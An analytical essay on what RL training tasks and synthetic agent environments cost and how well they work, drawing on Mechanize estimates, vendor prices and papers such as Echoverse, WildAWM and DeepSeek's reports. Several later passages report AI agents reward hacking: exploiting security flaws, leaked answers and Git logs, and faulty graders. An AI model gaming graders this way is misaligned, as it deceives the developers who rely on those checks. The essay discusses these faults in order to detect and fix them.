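Without double counting, the four open datasets in the table come to about 2,000 hours, or roughly one year of full-time work for one person. Adding ScaleCUA might triple the total, but that would still be only a few years of one person's work. The contractors' recordings for FDM-1 amount to about 20 working years, and its video collection to 5,500. Even if only 1% of that video showed office work, it would provide 110,000 hours, around fifty times as much as the four open datasets. But the labels would be less reliable, and most of the instructions would be missing.

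The cost of recording does not explain why the open datasets are small. At AgentNet's rate of $9 an hour, a million hours would cost $9 million. If the work required specialists at $100 an hour, it would cost $100 million, a tenth of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on RL environments in a year. These figures leave out recruitment and checking, which may be harder to expand than the budget. Storage adds little. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Standard Intelligence, reports in *Standard Intelligence* that the company's 30-petabyte storage system cost less than $500,000. If that system holds the company's whole video collection, storage cost less than five cents per hour of video.

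An employer already pays for the work, so recording it adds even less to the cost. Under the assumptions above, Meta's American staff would produce about 37 million hours of recordings a year, exceeding FDM-1's entire video collection in less than four months. But many of those hours would show people at one company doing similar jobs with the same internal tools. An agent could learn a lot from them about menus and keyboard shortcuts but still have almost no examples of how a hospital corrects a patient's bill.

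## Estimating how many tasks training needs and what they cost

AgentNet's annotators recorded everyday computer work for about $9 an hour, but an RL task also needs an environment and a grader. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) tried to estimate how much of this material developers would need. They wrote it for Mechanize, which benefits if AI labs think they need many environments. Its investors include Dwarkesh Patel and Sholto Douglas, who disagreed about how soon an agent would do someone's taxes.

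### From compute to years of tasks

Barnett and colleagues began with the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1, which by their figures used about 600,000 mathematics problems and 6 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip). If a person needs five minutes for each problem, doing them all once would take 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break.

Barnett and colleagues then considered a developer who uses as much compute for RL as the leading labs were using for pretraining, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a thousand times R1's figure. If task time has to grow in proportion, the developer needs roughly 6,000 years of it. They thought 10,000 years was probably the right order of magnitude.

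These are calendar years of 8,760 hours, so 6,000 of them contain 52.6 million hours, or about 26,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This affects their comparison with Windows Server 2008, the video game GTA V and Red Hat Linux 7.1, each of which they say took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort. If those are ordinary working years, the training tasks would contain more than twice as much work as any of the three.

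The estimate depends heavily on one ratio. R1 used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for each hour of task time, counting every attempt at every problem:

task time needed = total compute ÷ compute per hour of task time

Barnett and colleagues kept this ratio fixed by assuming that future developers would make as many attempts at each task, and as many passes through the set, as DeepSeek did. They said they had little data on whether that would hold. There are good reasons to expect the ratio to rise, since harder tasks need more attempts before one succeeds and larger models use more compute per word. If the ratio rose fourfold, 1,500 years of tasks would use up the same compute.

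The five minutes per problem is a guess too, and the answer moves in step with it. At 15 minutes, 6,000 years becomes 18,000.

The calculation only estimates how much task time would use up a budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the way R1's training did. An agent might learn to close a company's accounts with far less task time, or still fail after far more. Labs have made progress with smaller sets of tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) Even at $2,000 each, that many tasks would cost only about $49 million.

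### What 6,000 years of tasks would cost

If each task would take a skilled person eight hours, the 52.6 million hours amount to about 6.6 million tasks. Most of the prices that people in the industry gave Barber and Denain in January 2026 were between $200 and $2,000 per task. At those prices, all the tasks together would cost between $1.3 billion and $13 billion.

*Illustration: tasks needed to use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL compute. The eight-hour length is an assumption, and the prices are not specific to tasks of that length.*

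| Compute per hour of task time | Task time | Eight-hour tasks | Cost at $200 to $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of R1's | 24,000 years | 26 million | $5.3–53 billion |
| Same as R1's | 6,000 years | 6.6 million | $1.3–13 billion |
| Four times R1's | 1,500 years | 1.6 million | $0.33–3.3 billion |
| Ten times R1's | 600 years | 0.66 million | $0.13–1.3 billion |

The low end of the price range is hard to believe for tasks this long. Someone may have to solve a task to be sure that it is possible, and eight hours of work at $100 an hour costs $800, not including the environment and the grader. Solving all 6.6 million tasks once at that rate would cost $5.3 billion. Some experts charge much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, which would bring the cost of a single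 eight-hour solution to $3,200.

Developers can avoid part of this expense. A task built from a finished piece of work comes with a solution, and one design can produce many similar tasks. Greenblatt thinks developers would often make environments in batches this way. Developers can also reuse tasks to train several models, until the tasks become too easy.

So the tasks in the central case might cost several billion dollars. By comparison, OpenAI alone was projected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The cost would not stop a leading lab that was convinced it needed the tasks, but it would be a serious obstacle for a small lab.

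Barnett and colleagues compare their figure with one for GPT-3, the 2020 language model whose success they expect RL to repeat. It was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which they estimate would take people tens of thousands of years to write. OpenAI didn't have to pay for any of that writing, and Barnett and colleagues wanted a similarly free source of RL tasks.

### Replication training

They propose replication training, in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves in exactly the same way. A grader can check the new program by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

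The simplest examples are small command-line tools, such as one that computes a hash, a short string used to identify a file. Each file has one correct hash, so a copy of the tool that produces a different one is wrong. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with obscure hashing and encryption tools, then moving on to websites, professional software and games. Copying a large program would require the model to follow a long specification closely, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep working through a task that would take a programmer months.

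This is a sensible answer to a shortage of programming tasks because so much software exists, but much of the cost remains. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering, and the developer also has to keep the original program out of the model's reach, since a copy would pass every test. Public code also yields fewer tasks than its volume suggests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that began with 450,000 pull requests. Filtering for clear problem descriptions and working tests left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty pull requests.

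A count in years also doesn't show how varied the tasks are. A faithful copy of GTA V would supply 10,000 years of task time but only one task. A developer would need many different smaller programs, and the model would mainly learn from them how to program to a precise specification. Barnett and colleagues concede that exact replication is unusual in everyday software work, apart from jobs such as moving a program to another language. They doubt that it would teach a model to manage a project or make open-ended plans. Replication also can't cover tasks that have no original to copy, such as settling a disputed insurance claim.

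### Comparing the price of a task with its compute

In August 2025 the same three researchers approached the cost from the other direction, starting with the compute that a developer spends on each task. Erdil and colleagues reached their figure of $2,400 as follows:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's lifetime

The 500,000-token figure was a projection. In their experience, an attempt at a demanding RL task already used about 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had found that the length of such transcripts was growing fivefold a year. The figure of 64 attempts came from R1's training, as they described it. The $15 figure was the public price of output from xAI's Grok 4 model. They used a selling price because compute used for training can't also serve paying customers.

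In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt guessed a much lower figure of $10 to $1,000 for RL on a hard programming task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. The estimates differ because the other calculation uses a cost of $7.50 per attempt. Its total of 320 attempts, from 64 in each of five runs, is well within Greenblatt's range.

Greenblatt's reasons were that labs also train on many smaller tasks, that models don't always write long chains of reasoning, and that public prices include a markup over what the compute costs the lab. He thought this markup could easily be a factor of three. He accepted that the gap would be smaller for the hardest programming tasks alone.

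*Illustration: how the compute cost of one task changes with the assumptions.*

| Assumption changed | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (Erdil and colleagues) | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| 16 attempts, as in the spreadsheet example | $120 | $600 |
| Compute at a third of the public price | $160 | $800 |
| All three changes | $8 | $40 |

Small disagreements about each assumption multiply into a sixtyfold difference in the last row. The markup is the most important assumption in principle, because a lab gives up $15 of revenue per million tokens only if it could have sold them at that price. A lab with spare capacity would lose much less.

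Chip rental prices give a second way to check. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which are rough assumptions for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Then 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $830 million. At $480 per task, compute for the 6.6 million tasks in the earlier illustration would cost $3.2 billion. The $830 million estimate is probably too low, because RL tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining, but the comparison suggests that Greenblatt was right about the direction of the error.

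The rental figure also casts doubt on the June claim by Barnett and colleagues that expanding RL would not raise total costs much because compute dominates the cost of training. At $200 to $2,000 each, 6.6 million tasks would cost more than the compute for the run, perhaps many times more. Reusing the tasks in five runs would bring the two costs closer together. The claim holds only if replication training or something like it makes tasks much cheaper, but Barnett and colleagues argued in August that cheap tasks waste compute.

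Greenblatt agrees with the weaker form of that argument. He thinks it could be reasonable to spend within a factor of ten of the compute cost on each environment. He points out that a billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, about the cost of an hour of a decent software engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He doesn't claim to know which would train the better agent.

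### What labs buy

An especially complex programming task can cost $20,000, according to Barber and Denain, but this is rare. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A researcher at a newer lab had seen contracts for $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy around 500 tasks at $800 each.

Labs may also pay for the software in which the tasks take place. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for OpenAI. Copies of complicated products cost more. One person told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of Slack cost around $300,000, and andersonbcdefg says in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that labs sometimes pay millions for copies of programs such as Salesforce. One copy can host hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task may still be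 modest. A $300,000 copy with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

A task's price depends heavily on whether the lab buys it exclusively. Two founders independently said that labs pay four to five times more for exclusive access. A $2,000 price could therefore be for a hard task that several labs can buy or a much simpler task reserved for one.

The labs buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants many suppliers so that competition will lower prices. OpenAI uses fewer but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Google already owns programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it has less need for copies of them. Vendors' revenue doesn't include work done inside the labs, which may be most of the effort at DeepSeek. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese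 business site Huxiu (虎嗅), relays a report that as many as nine in ten DeepSeek researchers work on data.

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of it went on software, or about 8% to 76% of the tasks in the central illustration. The $1 billion is about a twentieth of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, though Anthropic is a smaller company.

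Anthropic may have spent much less than that. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Wing VC expected labs' spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would bring Anthropic's to perhaps a few hundred million. The earlier figure is for a plan under discussion, which is weaker evidence than signed contracts, but Wing VC's is an outsider's estimate and covers only coding and computer-use environments.

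### Spending in 2026

Later figures show fast growth, but most cover all data made by people, including written answers and ratings. Mercor, which finds experts to train and test models, took in $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop large models. The Information saw these figures in a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) relayed them in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year.

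Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. At its June revenue rate and $100 an hour, that would buy around 13 million hours of expert work a year. The central illustration contains 52.6 million hours of tasks, so Mercor alone already pays for enough labour to work through them all once in about four years. Much of that labour goes into other products, but there is clearly no absolute shortage of people willing to do the work.

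The rival firm Handshake estimated that leading AI companies' yearly spending on human data was approaching $1 billion, according to 黄 (2026) in *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？*. The figure is presumably per company, because Mercor alone was on course to receive more than that from model developers.

Environments are becoming a larger part of the business. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that by February, nearly half of the new data-training projects at Scale AI, one of the older data companies, involved RL environments. Halluminate has nine employees and builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive says that four of the five top American labs with closed models are customers, and that the company is profitable, with annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures, or around $50 million. A company that small could hardly earn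 so much unless labs found its product hard to get elsewhere.

High spending doesn't always reflect great need, however. A data buyer in China told 虎嗅 that large companies had approved huge budgets for both chips and data at the start of the year. Advanced chips were hard to get, the buyer said, but the money for data was already there, and buying more couldn't make the results worse. 虎嗅 puts Chinese companies' budget for advanced data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or about $150 million to $300 million. That is less than the $500 million that the six largest Chinese labs spend with American data firms alone, according to a Forbes estimate relayed by EconoTimes. Either the two figures cover different things or at least one of them is wrong.

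### Why good tasks are slow to make

Money can attract a lot of contractors quickly, but people who can oversee them are harder to find. A researcher told Barber and Denain that contractors need motivation as well as pay, and that someone has to make sure they aren't having a language model do the work. Vendors have a reason to stress quality control because they charge for quality, but researchers at labs complain about poor quality too. One said that everyone builds buggy copies of websites with AI and that many of the environments on sale are useless.

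虎嗅 describes a Beijing lab that ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan each. The next firm paid 12 to 15 yuan to organisers on university campuses, and the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan, less than half a dollar. Labs usually check 3% to 5% of an order, so contractors do the first 5% carefully and generate the rest with scripts.

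A buyer should be able to catch this. If 95% of the items are padding, a random sample of 20 is almost certain to include some. The trick works only if the buyer looks only at the start of the file or can't tell good work from padding. Labs have become stricter, and now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps. Suppliers whose data doesn't help can be permanently blacklisted. This test isn't fully reliable, because the same data may help one lab's model but not another's.

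RL tasks can also have hidden faults, such as openings for reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of code changes, where a model may find the solution. They were seeking support for a team to audit environments, so they had reason to stress the problem, but Xiaomi is a large company and this kind of leak is well known. They say Chinese labs typically assign too few people to find these faults, because project leads want senior researchers to improve model capabilities and many people consider slower development too great a drawback.

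More compute helps to find such faults, but testing hard tasks is expensive. Suppose a task is sound and the model has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, near the minimum pass rate that several people told Barber and Denain they wanted. The model would fail 64 times in a row on 27% of such tasks (0.98⁶⁴), making them look impossible. At $7.50 per attempt, those 64 attempts would cost $480 per task. The alternative is a blind solve, in which another expert attempts the task without seeing the answer. For an eight-hour task, that means paying for another day of an expert's time.

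An attempt that passes also needs checking, since it might be a hack. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Each time the developer closes a loophole, the model has to try again, and a more capable model may find loopholes that the previous model missed.

Expanding the workforce makes all of this harder. According to a Scale AI researcher interviewed in 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (October 2026), full-time staff whom a company has trained are more skilled, but there are fewer of them and they can't easily switch subjects. Contractors are more flexible, but the quality of each person's work is harder to guarantee. Vendors also can't always make one product for every lab, because some labs want agents graded only by automatic checks and others want scoring guides written by experts.

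Because of these difficulties, a lab can't immediately turn an extra billion dollars into a billion dollars' worth of good tasks, but supply may still grow. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Many will fail, but those that learn to check their work can grow, and Greenblatt expects the methods for making environments to improve. Models that write tasks could also speed up this growth if their tasks are good enough.

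### Did tasks come to cost a few thousand dollars?

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted a price of a few thousand dollars per task. They also predicted that labs would choose quality over quantity within about a year. They expected labs to rely less on crowds of low-paid contractors and more on full-time experts who spent months on the work.

They were right about the direction. According to 虎嗅, Handshake employed about 800 experts full-time by November 2026. Tasks have also become more elaborate. Shao reports that one task in Halluminate's benchmark of financial work requires an agent to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal keep changing. A professional would probably need several hours to do it, so designing and checking such a task could easily cost a few thousand dollars at the rates experts charge.

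The claim about price has much less support. In January 2026, five months after the prediction, $2,000 was near the top of the usual range in the United States. The American labs have not published what they pay, and no newer range for their suppliers has appeared. In China, 虎嗅 reports that a record of real user behaviour cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) in November. A complete record of complex work across several programs costs around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These prices cover recordings and other data as well as RL tasks, and Chinese labs may pay less than American ones. Still, the Chinese prices are no higher than the American prices of ten months earlier.

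On this evidence, the best specialist tasks could plausibly cost a few thousand dollars each, but there is no sign that this has become the normal price. Greenblatt's doubts about the average environment seem justified so far.

Tasks could become much more complex even if their price stays the same. Shao reports that Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, believes its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models. Over two years, that would make them 8 to 16 times as complex. If a task still cost $2,000 by then, suppliers would have become much more efficient. If the price rose in proportion to complexity, a task would cost $16,000 to $32,000, and labs would need far larger budgets to buy as many.

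## Checking whether models can build the training tasks

Handmade tasks usually cost hundreds of dollars each, and the experts who make them are hard to manage in large numbers. AI models can write tasks much more cheaply. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a pipeline, separate from the ScaleCUA dataset counted earlier, that makes computer-use tasks for $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task. At that price, the 6.6 million tasks in the earlier illustration would cost under $7 million instead of billions. This comparison overstates the savings because a one-dollar task is unlikely to contain eight hours of work, and even cheap tasks are useful only if agents learn from them.

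A synthetic environment is one that AI models mostly wrote, together with its tasks.

### From a workflow to a graded task

Microsoft's *Echoverse* post of July 2026 points out that much of the work people want to hand over sits behind a login, in email, banking and health records, where an agent can't practise on the live system. It describes how Pandya, Gupta and colleagues therefore built twelve stand-ins, which they call worlds. One of them, EchoStay, imitates a site for renting holiday homes.

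The process begins with the workflows that the agent should learn, such as finding a flat, setting the number of guests and paying. People write a few examples, and a model expands these into a specification and a list of claims that agents can check, for instance that the site has a booking page and stores the guest count.

Coding agents then write the application: a database, the program that reads and changes it, and the pages a user sees. The database also needs believable data. EchoStay's 3,700 listings come from a public dataset of real rentals, but no such dataset exists for bank accounts or medical orders, so the pipeline generates fictional ones. Other agents test each claim by clicking through the site and reading the database, and another group fixes whatever fails. The application moves to the next stage once at least 95% of the claims pass and no serious fault remains.

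Developers can also start from a real website or an invented person. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a coding agent that rebuilds a real website from screenshots. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Zhaoyang Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, a system in which a model makes up a person's job, contacts and current projects. The model then fills in that person's computer one day at a time, so that messages, files and purchases accumulate.

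Next, a model writes tasks about records that exist in the database. If a task asks for the price of a booking, a database query supplies the correct answer. If it asks for a change, the grader compares the database before and after the attempt to check for that change, such as a new booking with the right flat, dates and number of guests. In Echoverse, a language model makes the final comparison so that a rounded answer, such as $288 for a stored price of $287.62, counts as correct. That model isn't given the agent's account of what it did, so a false claim of success can't affect the grade.

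The developer still has to show that each task is possible. Pandya and colleagues give a checking agent the application's source code and database so that it can tell an impossible request from a hard one. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the developers replay a known solution from a clean start and then let an agent try five times without it. They keep the task only if at least two attempts succeed. WildAWM's developers have several open models attempt each task six times, three of them with a hint, and require at least one success.

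In the last step, WildAWM's pipeline sends back for revision any task that would teach nothing, either because all three attempts without a hint succeed or because the grader would pass a computer on which nobody has done anything. This checking and rewriting takes a lot of compute. The model that builds the tasks reads an average of about 70 million tokens and writes 1.1 million per task. Even at an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, the reading alone would cost $35 per task, though that is still much less than most handmade tasks cost.

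### How a model can write a task it can't reliably solve

A model can be used to write tasks that it can't yet do. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assembles a hard task from easy steps that a model has already completed, so the right answer is known.

Their pipeline gives a model an invented user profile and a picture of a desktop, and the model proposes a simple task. A second model carries it out in at most ten actions, and a third checks the screenshots. If the attempt only partly worked, a fourth model rewrites the instruction to describe what was achieved, so that the attempt counts as a success at the rewritten task. A fifth model looks at the resulting desktop and proposes a follow-up task. After up to six such steps, a sixth model merges them into one instruction that leaves out the details.

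The pipeline can replace a step that goes wrong with an easier one, but the agent that later receives the merged instruction has to work out all the steps and get every one right. If it succeeded at each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a six-step task only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). In tests on agents from 2025, success fell from 18% on one-step tasks to 4% on six-step tasks. Each trajectory cost about 60 cents, and human reviewers judged 91 of 100 examples feasible and realistic. These results show that the tasks were hard for the agents of the time, but not that an agent learns much from them.

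*WebGym* (Bai and Taymanov, 2026) takes the opposite approach and splits hard tasks into easier ones. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition, along with the pianist's name, a video of their final performance and the venue. The researchers divide this task into nine facts in three groups, and use combinations of the groups to make five easier tasks. An agent that always fails the full task may sometimes pass one of these, which gives RL some successes to learn from.

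DeepSeek relies on some answers being much easier to check than to find. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's lunch and dinner must together cost under 350 yuan, with looser limits for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all these rules may take a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan.

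The model that writes such a task also writes a program that solves it using only the agent's tools, such as one that lists the hotels in a city. It then makes the task harder and updates the solution and the grader to match. When DeepSeek tested 50 of the finished tasks, the model that made them solved 12% on the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

It is easy to generate tasks that are merely difficult. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds new tasks from its earlier ones over 15 rounds. The share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve within four attempts fell from 90% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. Most of the last round's tasks would give that model almost no successes to learn from.

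### Gains on software the agent had not seen

A higher score in the software used for training may only show that the agent has learned that software. A better test uses programs or websites that were not used in training.

DeepSeek ran a fairly clean version of this test. It made 1,827 synthetic environments with 4,417 tasks, then took a model that had finished imitation training and applied RL on those tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, whose environments it had not seen. RL on real search and coding environments alone did not improve those scores, so the model learned something from the synthetic tasks that it had not learned from the real ones. But agents in these tasks call functions rather than operate a screen. The synthetic tasks also made up only about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks DeepSeek lists for the finished model.

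WildAWM provides the best evidence for computer use. Wang and colleagues made 341 tasks that combine websites, files and other services. In one, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar. The agent must find the client's approval in a chat, compare an inventory with a parts list and a specification sheet, and put the right product in a shopping cart. Two products have the same specifications, so the agent must use their photographs to choose between them.

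The researchers trained two models using only 308 of the tasks, 100 to collect demonstrations from GLM-5.2, an open model, and 208 for RL. The larger model's average score across eight outside benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 53.4, and the smaller model's rose from 21.8 to 30.0. On OSWorld, the test of desktop tasks, the larger model's score rose from 33.2 to 49.2. *SoftwareGym* (2026) similarly reports that training on synthetic applications raised the share of OSWorld tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts from 41.4% to 57.0%, although the training data included none of OSWorld's own applications or tasks.

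Echoverse produced much larger gains in its own twelve worlds than on live websites. Pandya and colleagues trained a small model to imitate 21,009 successful trajectories from GPT-5.4. Its average score across the worlds, including some unfamiliar versions of two of them, rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. On two benchmarks of live websites, it rose from 66.5% to 71.5% and from 40.5% to 43.4%. The researchers expected a modest effect on the live tests, which mostly involve reading public pages, because the worlds mostly involve changing private records. A closer match between the training world and the live site helped more. In an earlier version of the training mix, adding a world that imitates a code-hosting site raised the score on the live GitHub site from 58.5% to 63.4%.

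The researchers then applied RL in five of the worlds, which raised the score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. With 25 test tasks per world, the gain is equivalent to about eleven or twelve more successes out of 125. The held-out tasks used the same software as the training tasks, so the result shows that RL can improve an agent beyond imitation on familiar software, but it isn't evidence of skill on unseen software.

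WebGym sends agents to real websites instead of copies, with nearly 300,000 tasks. Training raised a small model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had never visited, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5 without such training. But agents can't safely practise making payments or changing patients' records on real websites, and many of the tasks are searches for information, such as the product code of a kitchen benchtop.

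DeepSeek has since made synthetic tasks a much larger part of its training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes training the model itself to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. Several agents build each programming task and others attempt it, while a separate inspector looks for errors and loopholes. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm after pretraining and credits the new data and environments with essentially all the gains from that stage. Scores on outside programming benchmarks rose as RL continued. The developer's judgement about what improved a full-scale model is valuable, but DeepSeek did not publish a controlled comparison of the synthetic environments with other data. It also calls the model's ability to write its own tasks "far from perfect".

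### Whether more environments keep helping

*Agent-World* (2026) provides the clearest measurements. It trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, quickly up to 500 environments and more slowly after that. On one test of web search, the score rose from 7% to 47%.

Pandya and colleagues compared adding environments with adding trajectories. When they increased the number of trajectories from 6,400 to about 20,000 in the same environments, the score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6% on one live-web benchmark and fell from 40.1% to 37.2% on the other. When they added environments instead, the score on the first benchmark was highest with the full set of twelve. This suggests that an agent can reach a point where more trajectories from the same few environments no longer help it much. Twelve environments are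 too few, however, to show where the gains from adding more would end.

In WebGym, an agent trained on half the website domains reached 31.0%, while one trained on all of them reached 34.5%. Other choices mattered more. The researchers gained a further 8.4 points by changing the mix of easy and hard tasks and setting a lower limit on the number of steps. (These are the best scores during each run, which flatters all of them a little.)

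*Results of six systems. Scores come from different tests, so they are not comparable between rows.*

| System | Training material | Result on unseen software | Effect of more environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,827 environments, 4,417 tasks | Gains on three tool-use benchmarks | Not in main results |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Large set of synthetic tasks, size not stated | Programming scores rose during RL | Not in main results |
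| WebGym | Nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites | 26.2% to 42.9% | 31.0% with half the domains, 34.5% with all |
| Echoverse | 12 worlds | 66.5% to 71.5% and 40.5% to 43.4% | Helped up to 12 |
| WildAWM | 341 tasks | Average of 42.8 to 53.4 on eight benchmarks | Not in main results |
| Agent-World | 1,978 environments | 18.4% to 38.5% on four tool-use tests | Helped, but more slowly after 500 |

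A survey of the field, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), concludes that gains grow with the logarithm of the number of environments but level off quickly unless the environments are diverse. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 environments to 10,000 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before, which is affordable for a while if environments are cheap.

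### Broken copies and faulty graders

Software that a model has just written tends to have bugs, and an agent can't learn to book a flat if the booking button does nothing. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 web environments and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8% were feasible.

A single fault can ruin many tasks. In EchoStay, a faulty control for the number of guests meant that only 48% of the affected bookings could succeed, and fixing it raised this to 78%. In another world, repairs to the pages and their loading speed raised the number of tasks solved in one group of 37 from 0 to 36. Human testers often miss such faults, because a person can set the guest count without difficulty while an agent silently leaves it at the default. After two rounds of repairs to EchoStay, a model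 trained there scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. The test tasks changed along with the software, so some of that gain may not come from extra skill.

Wang and colleagues measured the value of checking more directly. They built several training sets, each leaving out one check, and trained the same small model on each set. The untrained model averaged 29.5 on three outside benchmarks, and the model trained on fully checked tasks averaged 35.3. One of the checks requires the grader, a language model and an investigating agent to agree about every attempt. Without that check, the average was 28.8, no better than without training. Individual scores moved erratically, and removing some checks raised a few of them, so small differences between versions mean little. The finding that unchecked tasks can be worthless is more convincing because it fits the Echoverse results.

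Graders are the harder problem. *SCALECUA* reports that 94.5% of its generated graders run, but a grader that runs can still be wrong. People who checked AgentSynth's verifier agreed with it 88% of the time. In a separate test, the verifier accepted 12% of attempts that had narrowly missed the goal, such as by saving a file under almost the right name. WildAWM's graders agreed with a majority of stronger AI judges on 95 of 100 attempts.

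A grader with 95% accuracy may be far too inaccurate for hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every success and also 5% of the failures. The grader will then pass 6.9% of the attempts, and 71% of those passes will be false, so RL would mostly reinforce whatever behavior led the grader to accept failures.

The errors also tend to get worse during training, because an agent that happens to find a loophole gets rewarded for using it. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek frequently saw its agents attempt reward hacking. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and others found answers that had leaked through the services they used to download software packages.

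Established benchmarks have faulty graders too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) collects several audits, including one in which OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in a well-known programming benchmark to be broken. A developer who pays experts for tasks therefore needs many of the same checks. Models can carry out most of these checks, so bugs and bad graders seem to increase the compute and engineering needed for synthetic data rather than put a fixed limit on it.

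### What the copies leave out

Models asked to write many applications of the same type tend to produce similar ones. *SoftwareGym* describes this as a drift towards the same layouts and ways of interacting. An agent might therefore learn little more from a thousand such applications than from ten.

Developers can force some variety. Pandya and colleagues built a world made up entirely of date pickers, the small calendars on booking sites. It had 100 pages, with six basic designs in ten settings, and the test used ten designs the agent had never seen. Training on this world and a similar one for search filters raised the agent's score on the unseen calendars from 34.0% to 57.3%. The agent had learned something general about choosing dates, but the training still left it far below GPT-5.4, which scored 94.7% on the same test.

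Copies are also tidier than real websites. *WebForge* (2026) describes adding pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to generated sites, because agents will encounter these on the web. Amazon AGI Lab warns that an agent trained on sites where most buttons do nothing will learn a single route through the task and fail as soon as something unexpected happens. But real websites can block agents. A growing share did so during WebGym's training, so its developers had to keep a list of sites to avoid.

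Pandya and colleagues found that training on a shallow copy of a website might even make a model worse. They built two versions each of a recipe site and an AI model-sharing site. The shallow versions had short, self-contained tasks, while the deep versions had tasks in which early choices affected later steps. On the live recipe site, training on the shallow version lowered the score from 80% to 75%, while the deep version raised it to 85%. On the live model-sharing site, the shallow version left the score at 48%, while the deep version raised it to 65%. Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so the five-point drop is a difference of one or two tasks. The deep version's 17-point advantage on the model-sharing site is less likely to be due to chance.

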